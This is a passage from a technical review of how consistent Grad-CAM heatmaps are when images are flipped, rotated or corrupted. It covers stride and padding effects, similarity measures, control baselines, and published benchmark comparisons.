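where $i$ is the width of the layer's input, $k$ the width of the filter or window and $s$ the stride. In words, the last window must end exactly at the edge. They give a similar proof for mirroring. In the five-cell example, $(5-2) \bmod 2 = 1$, so the condition fails.

VGG-16 meets this condition, but ResNet-50 does not. VGG-16 shrinks its feature maps with windows two cells wide, and the widths 224, 112, 56 and 28 are all even, so its sampling positions line up after a flip. ResNet-50 uses windows and filters of odd width in its main path. On an image 224 pixels wide, these windows start at the outermost column of padding on the left but never reach the outermost column on the right, so the sampling positions don't line up after a flip.

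The offsets add up to almost a full cell by the last stage of a standard ResNet-50. The seven columns of that stage are centred on pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192, counting from the left edge. After a flip, they are centred on pixels 223, 191 and so on down to 31 of the original photograph. Once the second map is flipped back, each column represents a spot 31 pixels away from the one it represented before. The hot spot need not move that far, because the patches behind neighbouring cells overlap heavily and trained filters may partly make up for the offset.

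Bökman and Kahl saw a trace of this offset in their networks' accuracy. Mirroring all of a network's filters should have the same effect as mirroring the photographs, so accuracy should barely change, since photographs are about equally easy to recognise either way. But for a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6%. With the newer training recipe, which used a different image size, accuracy was 80.3% both before and after mirroring. Bökman and Kahl attribute the difference to the width of 224 pixels, which stays even through repeated halving. At 225 pixels, every layer that the network halves has an odd width, so the positions line up.

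A one-pixel difference in image width and height also changed the result in an experiment by Edixhoven and colleagues. They built a small network whose filters guaranteed, in theory, that it could not distinguish an image from the same image rotated by 90 degrees, then trained it to distinguish the two. It learned to do this perfectly with images of 32 by 32 pixels but could not learn it with images of 33 by 33 pixels.

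Networks also learned to use this loophole when their training task did not require it. In a ResNet-18 designed for rotation equivariance and trained to classify ImageNet photographs, the mismatch between feature maps in the last stage grew during training and ended higher than in the untrained network. Grad-CAM usually takes its feature maps from that stage. *Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) reports that misaligned strides also disturbed the attention maps of networks built to be equivariant. Attention maps, which weight regions inside a network, differ from Grad-CAM maps but depend on the same grids.

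Convolutional layers add a border of zeros, called padding, around their input. A filter near the edge covers some of these zeros, so a network can learn where the edge is and respond differently to the same pattern in different places. An equal border on all sides looks the same after a flip or a quarter turn, but a shift moves the object closer to one edge. Edixhoven and colleagues found that padding had a large influence on how well their networks performed on unfamiliar rotations, but they could not explain why.

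Rotations by other angles add black corners. The border between the photograph and each corner is a strong edge that the original did not contain, and edge filters respond to it. Each deep cell draws on a large patch of the image, so this response can reach cells well inside the picture. Edixhoven and colleagues blackened everything outside a central circle in both training and test images to keep this effect out of their accuracy tests. These rotations also require interpolation, which calculates new pixel values from neighbouring ones and changes fine texture. The choice of interpolation method affected accuracy in their tests.

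### Fully connected layers and transformers

In VGG-16, fully connected layers follow the last feature maps, so the class score can depend on where a pattern appears as well as whether it appears.

The effect on Grad-CAM depends on the number of such layers. With only one, the gradient at each cell is a constant. If the gradients in the first section's worked example were constants of this kind, the original feature maps would give a score of 1.8, leaving out the bias, and their mirror images would give 2.2. The channel weights would stay at 0.5 and −0.25, so the Grad-CAM map would flip perfectly even though the score had changed.

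VGG-16 has several fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. A ReLU passes on a gradient only where its input is positive, so moving a pattern can switch some paths to the class score on and others off, which changes the channel weights. A flip can raise the weight of the tail channel and lower that of the head channel even if both feature maps have moved exactly as they should.

Vision transformers break the first condition in another way. They convert each patch of the image into a list of numbers, called a token, and add a position embedding, a learned list of numbers that marks the patch's place. After a flip, the dog's ear lies in a different patch and receives a different position embedding. The flip also mirrors the pixels inside each patch, so the patch may not produce a matching token.

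However, Bökman and Kahl cite work by Gruver and colleagues showing that transformers can follow shifts of the image more closely than convolutional networks, because convolutional networks lose information when they shrink their feature maps.

Applying Grad-CAM to a transformer also requires choices that can change the heatmap for the same image. Wall and colleagues identify six places in a standard transformer block that could supply the feature maps. The gradients can come from the patch tokens or from the class token, an extra token that collects information for the final decision. They count well over 100 plausible heatmaps for one widely used model, ViT-B/16, when they include these options across all the layers and maps made directly from attention. For one photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted the surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative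 of the expected map.

Maps from the last layer can be nearly blank. The classifier receives only the class token, so after the tokens exchange information for the last time, the patch tokens no longer affect the score and their gradients vanish. Rescaling the map may then turn tiny numerical differences into a vivid pattern that changes with every flip.

Wall and colleagues reviewed 175 papers, of which 26 justified their adaptation of Grad-CAM or explicitly based it on earlier work for transformers, while 101 cited only the original method or related methods designed for convolutional networks. Comparing the map of an image with the map of its flipped copy means little unless both come from the same layer, tokens and averaging rule.

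### From feature maps to picture

The last steps of Grad-CAM can hide a difference between two maps or make it look larger. A coarse grid hides small movements of the evidence within a cell. But if two cells have values of 0.50 and 0.49, a 3% change in either can move the peak from the first to the second, which may be on the far side of the image. Undoing a 30-degree rotation on a coarse 7-by-7 grid also blends neighbouring values, so the two maps would differ slightly even if the network's response rotated exactly with the image.

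The ReLU sets all negative cells to zero, so a cell that changes from −0.1 to −3 looks the same in the finished map. It also means that the map's total no longer corresponds to the class score. Two cells with weighted sums of 2 and −0.5 total 1.5, as do two cells with 1.5 and 0, but after the ReLU the totals are 2 and 1.5.

Rescaling hides a map's overall strength, and it can also make a region appear to change when its original value has not. Suppose the head has a value of 1 and the tail 0.5, and a flip lowers the head to 0.6 without affecting the tail. Dividing by the new maximum raises the tail's displayed value from 0.5 to 0.83, so the tail seems more important even though only the response to the head has changed.

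## How is a map tested for consistency, step by step?

A consistency test compares the Grad-CAM maps of an image and its transformed copy after bringing them into the same position. It needs a trained network, a set of images and the following steps:

1. Choose transformations that leave the correct class unchanged, and the strengths at which to apply them.
2. Run the network on each image and its transformed copy, and record both predicted classes with their probabilities.
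3. Compute both Grad-CAM maps for the same class and from the same layer.
4. Undo any flip, rotation, shift or change of size on the second map.
5. Mask the areas that are missing from either image, then rescale both maps.
6. Score how similar the two maps are.
7. Report images that kept their prediction separately from images whose prediction changed.

### Choosing transformations and strengths

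Unlike a flip, a rotation can be small or large, so the test needs a range of angles. For each transformation, Tětková and Hansen chose a range over which the network's classification performance fell by 10%, divided it into equal steps and made one altered copy of each image per step. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* uses a similar limit, at which the probability of the target class has dropped by 0.1 on average. Such limits make a rotation roughly comparable with a change of brightness, but they depend on the network. A network that tolerates rotation well would be tested at larger angles, so a comparison of two networks should use the same angles for both.

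The limits can also come from practice. In *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) varied the X-ray dose and rotation angle of synthetic mammograms because both can vary in a clinic. The similarity of the heatmaps fluctuated noticeably while the network's accuracy stayed stable. They tested Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM, two methods related to Grad-CAM, but not Grad-CAM itself.

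*COSE* draws from 61 evenly spaced strengths for each adjustable transformation and leaves out distortions that rarely occur naturally, such as shearing. Its networks were also trained with the transformations used in the test. Random crops need particular care. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks on brain scans with crops that could keep as little as 8% of the image, and did not assume that every crop preserved the relevant anatomy.

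### Which predictions count, and for which class?

Averaging consistency only over images whose prediction stays the same also favours easy images. Suppose a network keeps its prediction for 95 of 100 photographs after a 10-degree rotation, but for only 40 after a quarter turn. The quarter-turn average then covers only the 40 photographs that the network recognises most securely, so it may look better than the average for the small rotation. Reporting the number of images behind each average shows readers this difference in selection. A tester can also compare the two angles using only the photographs that kept their prediction at both.

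If the prediction changes, the tester must choose a class for the second map. As with the husky in the second section, a map for the original class shows whether the old evidence has moved, and a map for the new class shows what supports the new decision. Akter and colleagues' training method uses the network's top prediction for the untransformed image as the class for both maps. *COSE* instead pairs each map with the network's output for its own image.

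Switching classes can change the map even if the transformation had no effect on the feature maps. In the first section's worked example, the maps for the two classes come from the same untransformed image and have a correlation of −0.49.

If the model labels a husky "wolf" after the photograph is rotated, the tester can separate the effect of the rotation from that of switching classes by also computing the "wolf" map of the original photograph. Comparing this third map with the original "husky" map shows the effect of switching classes, and comparing it with the "wolf" map of the rotated photograph shows the effect of the rotation.

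### Lining up the two maps

*COSE* applies the inverse transformation to the second map. Tětková and Hansen instead transform the original map to match the new image. Either method works as long as both maps end up in the same coordinate frame.

Flips and quarter turns only rearrange cells, so software can undo them exactly on the small Grad-CAM grid. For other angles, enlarging the map before rotating it back reduces blending between neighbouring cells.

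The mask for a rotation is made by rotating a white image of the same size by the same angle and back, filling the gaps with black, and keeping only the pixels that are still fully white. For a square image and an angle of 30 degrees, about 85% of the frame remains. The maps should be rescaled after masking, because otherwise a peak in a corner that the rotation cut off would make the rest of the first map look faint beside the second.

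### Measuring similarity

The Pearson correlation measures whether two maps rise and fall together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the values of the two maps at position $i$, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the maps' averages. The result is 1 for maps with the same pattern, around 0 for unrelated patterns and −1 for opposite ones. Multiplying a map by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the result.

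In the previous section's example, a flip moved the peak from a dog's head to its tail. With the flip undone, the original map is 1, 0, 0, 0.5 and the second map is 0.5, 0, 0, 1. Both average 0.375, and their correlation is 0.4375/0.6875, or about 0.64. Almost two thirds of the numerator comes from the two empty cells, where both maps are 0.

The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of values, so a single extreme cell cannot dominate it. Grad-CAM's ReLU often leaves many cells at exactly zero, and software usually gives these tied cells their average rank.

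The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from the comparison of photographs. *COSE* uses it because it reflects human perception, and found similar results with the Pearson correlation. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ stands for a map's average, $\sigma^2$ for its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ for the covariance of the two maps. The first factor in the numerator and denominator compares overall brightness, and the second compares the patterns. The constants, 0.01 and 0.03 in *COSE*, prevent division by very small numbers. Software often computes SSIM in small windows and averages the results. A window that is blank in both maps then scores a perfect 1, so a large empty background raises the average.

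Other measures cover only the strongest regions. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels that the two maps have in common. Tětková and Hansen use the top 1,000 pixels. In a 224×224-pixel image, this is 2% of the area, slightly less than the 1,024 pixels covered by one cell of ResNet-50's last stage. For a Grad-CAM map from that stage, the measure would mostly show whether the peak had moved.

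Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one of them highlights. If two highlighted regions are equally large and share half their pixels, the top-$k$ overlap is 0.5 but the IoU is 0.33. The result also depends on which pixels count as highlighted. *MACE* (2020) compares Grad-CAM with other methods at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the top 5%, 15% and 25% of pixels to compare Grad-CAM maps from networks trained with ten different random seeds. Two of the network designs gave less consistent maps, and this was clearest at the 5% cut-off.

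Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares two ranked lists, such as the regions of an image in order of importance, and gives the most weight to the top:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{d-1}\,\frac{|A_{1:d}\cap B_{1:d}|}{d}$$

The fraction is the share of items that lists $A$ and $B$ have in common in their first $d$ places. The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights fall. At $p = 0.9$, the comparison of first places has a weight of 0.1, the comparison of the first two places 0.09, and so on.

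The choice of measure can decide the outcome, as the scores for the head-and-tail maps show:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation, with average ranks for ties | 0.78 |
| SSIM over the whole map, with the constants from *COSE* | 0.67 |
| Overlap of the single strongest cell | 0 |
| Overlap of the two strongest cells | 1 |
| IoU of cells above 0.4 | 1 |
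| IoU of cells above 0.6 | 0 |
| RBO with $p = 0.9$, if the lists agree from the second depth on | 0.90 |

The maps highlight the same two places in the opposite order. A tester could report a correlation to check whether the highlighted areas broadly match, or the overlap of the strongest cells to check whether the peaks match. Reporting both would have revealed the swap. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which applies Grad-CAM to pictures made from malicious software, reports four measures: Spearman correlation, SSIM, the overlap of the top 20% of pixels, and the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between pixel values.

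Whichever measure the tester picks, they should estimate its uncertainty from how much it varies between images. An enlarged Grad-CAM map may have 50,176 pixels, but if they all come from 49 cells, they are not independent pieces of evidence.

### Controls

A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing the highest and lowest scores one could reasonably expect. Rotating the original map by the chosen angle and back, without running the network again, shows how much interpolation alone lowers the similarity score.

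A half-cell shift illustrates the loss. Shifting the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 by half a cell splits the peak into two values of 0.5, and shifting it back gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. The correlation with the original row is 0.80, although no network was involved. For flips and quarter turns on the original grid, the same control should give exactly 1.

This control slightly overstates the error from interpolating the map, because it interpolates the map twice and the real test only once. It also doesn't measure the effect of interpolation on the photograph. To measure that effect, the tester can rotate the photograph, rotate it back, and compute a new Grad-CAM map for the upright but slightly blurred copy.

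The baseline for a consistency score is the score between maps of unrelated images. These maps can be similar because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and Grad-CAM maps are smooth. For example, two 7-by-7 maps might each show a round blob (a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5 cells), one centred on the middle cell and the other on the cell next to it. Their correlation is about 0.78, which is higher than the score of the head-and-tail maps. If maps of unrelated photographs typically score 0.78, then a score of 0.80 for an image and its rotated copy is little evidence of consistency.

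For a fair comparison, the unrelated maps should go through the same masking and rescaling as the real pairs. Medical scans may produce especially high scores by chance, since the same organ appears in roughly the same place in every image. Akter and colleagues also use maps of other images, but in training. Their method rewards the model when an image's map resembles the map of its transformed copy more than the maps of other images in the batch. Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* tests a different property, whether the same features affect the prediction and the explanation, and uses randomly generated explanations as a baseline. For map consistency, random noise would be too easy a baseline to beat, because it lacks the smooth central blobs that make real Grad-CAM maps resemble one another.

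The measurement also needs a check against a known answer. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) checked measures of a network's internal features this way, using networks built to be exactly equivariant and rotating their input in steps of half a degree. An existing measure, the local equivariance error, failed to detect the equivariance in any of these networks. A simple version for heatmaps is to pass a map and its exact mirror image through steps 4 to 6. Any score other than perfect agreement points to a mistake, such as flipping the map along the wrong axis.

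### Rank-biased overlap on noisy images

In *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025) used RBO to compare Grad-CAM with five related methods. They took 1,000 images from each of five collections, including ImageNet, pet photographs and skin lesions, and ran them through ResNet-50, VGG19, InceptionV3 and a vision transformer. They altered the images with noise, blur, JPEG compression and adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to mislead a network. They did not test flips or rotations.

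Sarkar and colleagues first used the QuickShift algorithm to divide each original image into patches of similar-looking pixels. They then averaged each heatmap within these patches, ranked the patches by their averages and compared the two rankings by rank-biased overlap (RBO) with $p = 0.9$. The same procedure would work for flips, since the original patches line up with the second heatmap once it is flipped back.

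They argue for using ranks because pixel differences can mislead. For one image from a set of cats and dogs, a slight change in the heatmap gave an RBO of 0.779 and a large change gave 0.502. The normalised $l_1$ distance, which adds up the absolute differences between pixels, was 0.289 for the slight change and 0.237 for the large one, so it wrongly rated the large change as smaller.

The final score is consistency multiplied by responsiveness. Consistency is the median RBO for images that kept their predicted class. Responsiveness measures how well the RBO value alone distinguishes changed predictions from unchanged ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored between 0.364 and 0.388 across all collections and types of damage, while Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients differently, scored between 0.410 and 0.437. Grad-CAM's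 scores ranged from 0.367 to 0.396 on the other two convolutional networks and varied more on the vision transformer, from 0.385 to 0.432.

The tables list only the product of consistency and responsiveness, so readers can't tell from them how stable the maps were. Grad-CAM's score of 0.374 for ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise could come from a consistency of 0.75 with responsiveness at the level of guessing, or from a consistency of 0.374 with perfect responsiveness.

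The strength of the noise also changed the ranking of the methods. When Gaussian noise increased from weak to medium, Eigen-CAM's score fell from 0.650 to 0.215, while Grad-CAM's fell only from 0.390 to 0.374. Sarkar and colleagues explain that Eigen-CAM's maps hardly change, which raises its score when predictions stay the same and lowers it when they change. But if the maps hardly changed, consistency should be close to 1, and for the product of consistency and responsiveness to be 0.215, responsiveness would have to be far worse than guessing.

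Under Gaussian blur, Grad-CAM scored 0.372 with RBO, 0.365 with Kendall's τ and 0.292 with Spearman's correlation. Kendall's τ counts how many pairs of patches appear in the same order in both rankings. Sarkar and colleagues attribute the similar scores to their choice of $p = 0.9$ in RBO, which they say gives nearly uniform weight to all patches. But by their formula, the weight falls from 0.1 at the first depth to 0.039 at the tenth and below 0.001 at the fiftieth.

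Some of the published numbers also look like copying errors. In the table of noise strengths, every value for strong noise is identical to the one for medium noise. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks has the same average scores, to three decimals, as the ordinary ResNet-50. Another table ranks HiResCAM, another variant of Grad-CAM, above Grad-CAM despite listing lower scores for HiResCAM. The ranking procedure is still usable, but the differences between methods need independent replication.

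## How consistent has Grad-CAM proved in published tests?

Grad-CAM usually does well when researchers rank attribution methods by consistency, and it came first in two of the comparisons below. But in one of those two, only about half of the highest values in a Grad-CAM map were still among the highest after a modest change to the image. In a third comparison, Grad-CAM came tenth out of eleven methods for stability under slight noise. The studies used different transformations, networks and measures, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

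### Flips and rotations in networks trained for them

*COSE*, by Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), tests Grad-CAM under transformations including left-to-right and upside-down flips, rotations of up to 135 degrees in either direction, shifts of up to 32 pixels, and photometric changes such as blur and altered brightness, contrast and colour.

The comparison covers seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients and two of its variants (BlurIG and Guided IG), SmoothGrad, and LIME. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies. The five image collections contain everyday objects (Caltech 101), tiny photographs (CIFAR-10), satellite images (EuroSAT), 102 kinds of flower and 200 species of bird.

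Daroya and colleagues used two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T), each in versions pre-trained with and without labels, for a total of eight types of model. Whether pre-training used labels made no significant difference to the results.

The test sorts pairs of maps by whether the prediction changed. If $M$ is the original map and $M'$ the second map with any geometric transformation undone, the scores are:

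$$\text{consistency} = \text{average of } \mathrm{SSIM}(M,M') \text{ over pairs with the same prediction}$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{average of } 1-\mathrm{SSIM}(M,M') \text{ over pairs with different predictions}$$

$$\text{combined score} = \frac{2 \times \text{consistency} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}} \times 100\%$$

Some pairs in the sensitivity score compare the finished network with an earlier stage of its training, on untransformed images that the two versions classify differently. The combined score therefore partly measures how the maps change as a network learns.

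The third formula gives the combined score as the harmonic mean of consistency and sensitivity, which stays close to the lower of the two. A map that never changes has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its combined score is 0. Maps that change equally whether or not the prediction changes can't score above 50%. If their average similarity is $s$ in both cases, consistency is $s$, sensitivity is $1-s$, and the combined score is $2s(1-s)$, which peaks at 50% when $s$ is 0.5.

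Grad-CAM had the highest average consistency of the seven methods, followed by Grad-CAM++ and BlurIG. It also had the highest combined score overall and came first in 65% of the settings. The table gives the combined scores with SSIM and with the Spearman correlation. The Spearman results are in the supplement to *COSE*.

| Method | Combined score with SSIM | Combined score with Spearman |
|---|---|---|
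| Grad-CAM | 64.66% | 77.84% |
| BlurIG | 63.23% | 62.91% |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.33% | 59.60% |
| LIME | 60.11% | 66.88% |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94% | 58.65% |
| Guided IG | 54.73% | 56.03% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.59% | 56.41% |

Grad-CAM leads in both sets of results, but its lead over the runner-up is 1.4 percentage points on SSIM, where BlurIG is second, and 11 points in the other set, where LIME is second. Daroya and colleagues call the two sets very similar, but a reader who saw only the SSIM column would conclude that Grad-CAM and BlurIG were nearly equal.

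Grad-CAM's score also depended on the network. These are its combined scores with SSIM:

| Images | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 61.86% | 63.50% | 67.15% | 68.66% |
| Tiny photographs | 62.29% | 66.74% | 69.66% | 71.54% |
| Satellite images | 62.27% | 65.47% | 66.49% | 70.31% |
| Flowers | 61.90% | 62.78% | 67.38% | 68.31% |
| Birds | 44.01% | 60.61% | 62.51% | 64.80% |

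Grad-CAM scored higher on the two transformers than on the two convolutional networks in every collection. The advantage came from sensitivity, since consistency was slightly higher on the convolutional networks. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's five scores average 58.5%, compared with 60.7% for BlurIG.

ResNet-50's low score on the birds, 44.01%, accounts for that gap. A consistency of 0.90 and a sensitivity of 0.29 would produce almost the same score, so the maps could still have been stable. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM highlights large areas and so misses the small differences that separate bird species. The maps may then lose points for changing too little when the label switches to a similar species, as in the earlier example of the husky and the wolf.

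How far the results apply to other networks depends on how those networks were trained. Daroya and colleagues trained every network on the transformations used in the test. They argue that a network should treat familiar transformations as it did in training, so it is reasonable to expect matching maps. In a network trained on few upside-down photographs, a vertical flip may instead move information to other channels, as Lenc and Vedaldi measured in AlexNet, and the Grad-CAM maps could follow the object less well.

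The supplement to *COSE* also gives consistency scores for single images whose prediction stayed the same:

| Image and transformation | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite image, vertical flip | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Bird, rotation | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Everyday object, vertical shift | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Flower, change of brightness | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Tiny photograph, change of colour | 0.71 | 0.37 |

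In these examples, Grad-CAM was far more consistent than Integrated Gradients. Its lowest score came from a colour change, which did not move anything in the image. Five hand-picked images cannot show how often that happens. A vertical flip is also an easy test on a satellite image, which has no natural upright position. For horizontal flips, the main paper shows a bird photograph in which Grad-CAM highlighted the chest before and after the flip.

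### A 15-degree rotation on standard networks

In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, a 2026 workshop paper, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP (a relative of Integrated Gradients that uses random reference images) and LIME. They tested ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16 with their standard ImageNet weights and no extra training.

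They used five changes, each at a single strength: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel horizontal shift, a 50% increase in brightness, Gaussian noise, and heavy JPEG compression. They scored only image pairs with the same predicted class, and Grad-CAM had the highest composite score for every combination of network and image collection. These are the average scores for ImageNet:

| Method | SSIM | Spearman correlation | IoU of the 100 highest values |
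|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 |

The Spearman values in this table differ from the published ones because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale the correlation $\rho$ to $(\rho+1)/2$, so a published value of 0.5 means no correlation. Their 0.603 for Integrated Gradients corresponds to a correlation of only 0.21, and their 0.966 for Grad-CAM corresponds to 0.93. On two other image collections, CIFAR-10 and the everyday scenes of MS COCO, Grad-CAM's correlations were 0.80 and 0.76.

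The last column shows a weakness that the other two do not. An IoU of 0.314 means that two sets of 100 values share about 48 members. The study compares maps with three colour channels, so if the single Grad-CAM map fills all three, the top 100 values cover only about 33 pixels, far less than one cell of the Grad-CAM grid. Like the top-1,000 overlap in the previous section, the measure therefore mainly shows whether the peak has moved. For example, if the peak stayed in place in half the images, with an IoU of 0.6, and moved to another cell in the rest, with no overlap, the average would be 0.3.

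The test has a serious limitation for rotations and shifts. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar note that geometric transformations break the alignment between the maps, but they describe no step that undoes the transformation before the maps are compared. A map that followed the object perfectly would therefore score lower than one that stayed still.

The missing step probably hurts Grad-CAM less than the other methods. A 15-degree rotation moves a point 56 pixels from the centre of the image by about 15 pixels, roughly half a Grad-CAM cell. A hot spot several cells wide still overlaps most of its old position, while a thin line of important pixels in an Integrated Gradients map may not overlap its own at all. Some of Grad-CAM's lead may therefore come from its coarse grid rather than from following the object more faithfully.

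The small number of surviving pairs is also a concern. Averaged over networks and collections, only 30.9% of images kept their predicted class after the rotation, 34.5% after noise, 1.0% after compression, 0.8% after brightening and 0.1% after the shift, so the scores provide little evidence about shifts. On MS COCO, the networks had a new output layer for 80 categories but no fine-tuning, so their predictions there may have been close to arbitrary.

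Several of the published figures contradict one another. The reported average share of unchanged predictions on ImageNet is 63.3%, but the highest shares listed for the five changes are 88.1%, 94.4%, 11.7%, 9.0% and 0.6%, so the average could not exceed 41%. Grad-CAM's composite score on ImageNet is between 0.790 and 0.829 in the text, depending on the network, but averages 0.722 in the table. The gaps between methods are large, so their ranking may well stay the same after a correction, but the exact values need checking.

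### Rotation compared with brightness

Tětková and Hansen did line up the maps before comparing them, but they tested eight other attribution methods rather than Grad-CAM. Their results show how attribution maps can behave under rotation, but not how Grad-CAM behaves.

They asked whether the maps were as stable as the predictions. For each transformation, they plotted two curves against its strength. One shows the correlation between the original map and the map of the altered image, and the other shows the probability of the correct class, shifted so that it starts at 1. They then measured the area under each curve as a share of the largest possible area and divided one by the other:

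$$S = \frac{\text{area under the correlation curve}}{\text{area under the probability curve}}$$

A ratio below 1 means the maps were less stable than the predictions. For example, if the correlation curve fills 38% of its rectangle and the probability curve fills 95%, the ratio is 0.4.

On 391 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 trained with many kinds of augmentation gave these ratios:

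| Method | Brightness | Rotation of up to 18 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients | 0.468 | 0.127 |
| Gradients multiplied by the input | 0.330 | 0.126 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.478 | 0.209 |
| Deconvolution | 0.975 | 0.434 |
| Guided Backprop | 1.005 | 0.819 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, three variants | 0.632 to 0.923 | 0.480 to 0.796 |

Seven of the eight methods were less stable under rotation than under changes of brightness. The exception was one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, which scored 0.691 for rotation and 0.662 for brightness. The pattern was similar for VGG16 and a small EfficientNetV2.

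Guided Backprop had high ratios, but a stable map can be uninformative. Tětková and Hansen cite earlier work showing that Guided Backprop and Deconvolution depend little on the network and partly reconstruct the input image. They also found that both methods did poorly at identifying the pixels that mattered to the prediction.

Training with more augmentation did not make the maps more stable. Tětková and Hansen trained one ResNet-50 with a wide range of random transformations and another with only random crops, horizontal flips and erased patches. The two networks' ratios for brightness differed negligibly, and the conclusion was the same for the other transformations. This gives reason to doubt that augmentation will fix Grad-CAM's maps, but it doesn't test the idea directly, because Grad-CAM takes its positions from deep feature maps, and augmentation can make those features more equivariant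 even if the gradients at individual pixels remain erratic.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also report lower stability for geometric changes (0.497) than for photometric ones (0.557), using a composite score averaged over Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP. They did not realign the maps, so a gap like this would appear even if every map had followed its object.

Daroya and colleagues, who did realign the maps, found a different pattern. Averaged over all seven methods, consistency fell with stronger photometric changes but changed little with stronger geometric ones. This may be because the networks had been trained on rotations of every size in the test. None of these studies reports Grad-CAM's average consistency at a series of rotation angles, or for horizontal flips alone, on networks with ordinary training.

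### Noise and blur

Tests with noise avoid the alignment problem because nothing in the image moves. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) studied networks that detect malaria parasites in microscope images of single blood cells. They used Spearman correlation to compare the Grad-CAM maps of clean and damaged images. They damaged the images with Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) or blur, each at six strengths.

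Under mild damage, the correlation stayed above 0.9. It fell as the damage grew, roughly in step with the network's confidence. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), the map still highlighted the original region, though more faintly and over a wider area. At 0.5, the highlighted region had moved substantially. Blur changed the maps less, which makes sense because Grad-CAM relies on coarse patterns, and blur removes fine texture but leaves the parasite's broad shape.

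The stability of the maps also varied by network, and EfficientNet-B0's were the least stable overall. Correlations had already declined under moderate Gaussian noise for every network except ResNet-18. At the strongest Gaussian noise, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing between "healthy" and "infected". Kanamugire and Djoumessi do not report excluding images from the map comparison when the prediction changed, so some of the decline at high noise may reflect changed predictions. They are more concerned about intermediate noise, where the prediction often remains correct while the map deteriorates, because a clinician would have no sign that the map had become unreliable.

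A correlation above 0.9 may also be easier to reach here than on ordinary photographs, because each image shows one cell and the maps tended to highlight the centre. The study did not test flips or rotations, although training included horizontal flips and random rotations.

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a paper from the same 2026 workshop as the Feature Attribution Stability Suite, reach a less favourable result for Grad-CAM. They compared eleven methods on ImageNet and ten collections of medical images, using only correctly classified images. One of their six measures is called sensitivity:

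$$\mathrm{SENS}(x) = \max_{\|e\| \le r} \|g(x+e) - g(x)\|$$

Here $g(x)$ is the map for image $x$, $e$ is a small disturbance such as noise, and $r$ limits its size. The formula gives the largest change in the map that any such disturbance causes. A low value is good here, whereas a high sensitivity is good in *COSE*, so a reader who compared the two studies and missed this difference would rank the methods backwards.

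The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* lists these results for Grad-CAM on ImageNet:

| Network | Grad-CAM's sensitivity (lower is better) | Place among eleven methods |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.575 | 10th |
| ViT-Base | 0.400 | 8th |
| CLIP | 0.299 | 4th |

On ResNet-50, only SmoothGrad, which scored 0.773, was less stable than Grad-CAM (lower scores mean more stable heatmaps). Integrated Gradients was more stable than Grad-CAM here, scoring 0.350, though it did much worse in the other comparisons.

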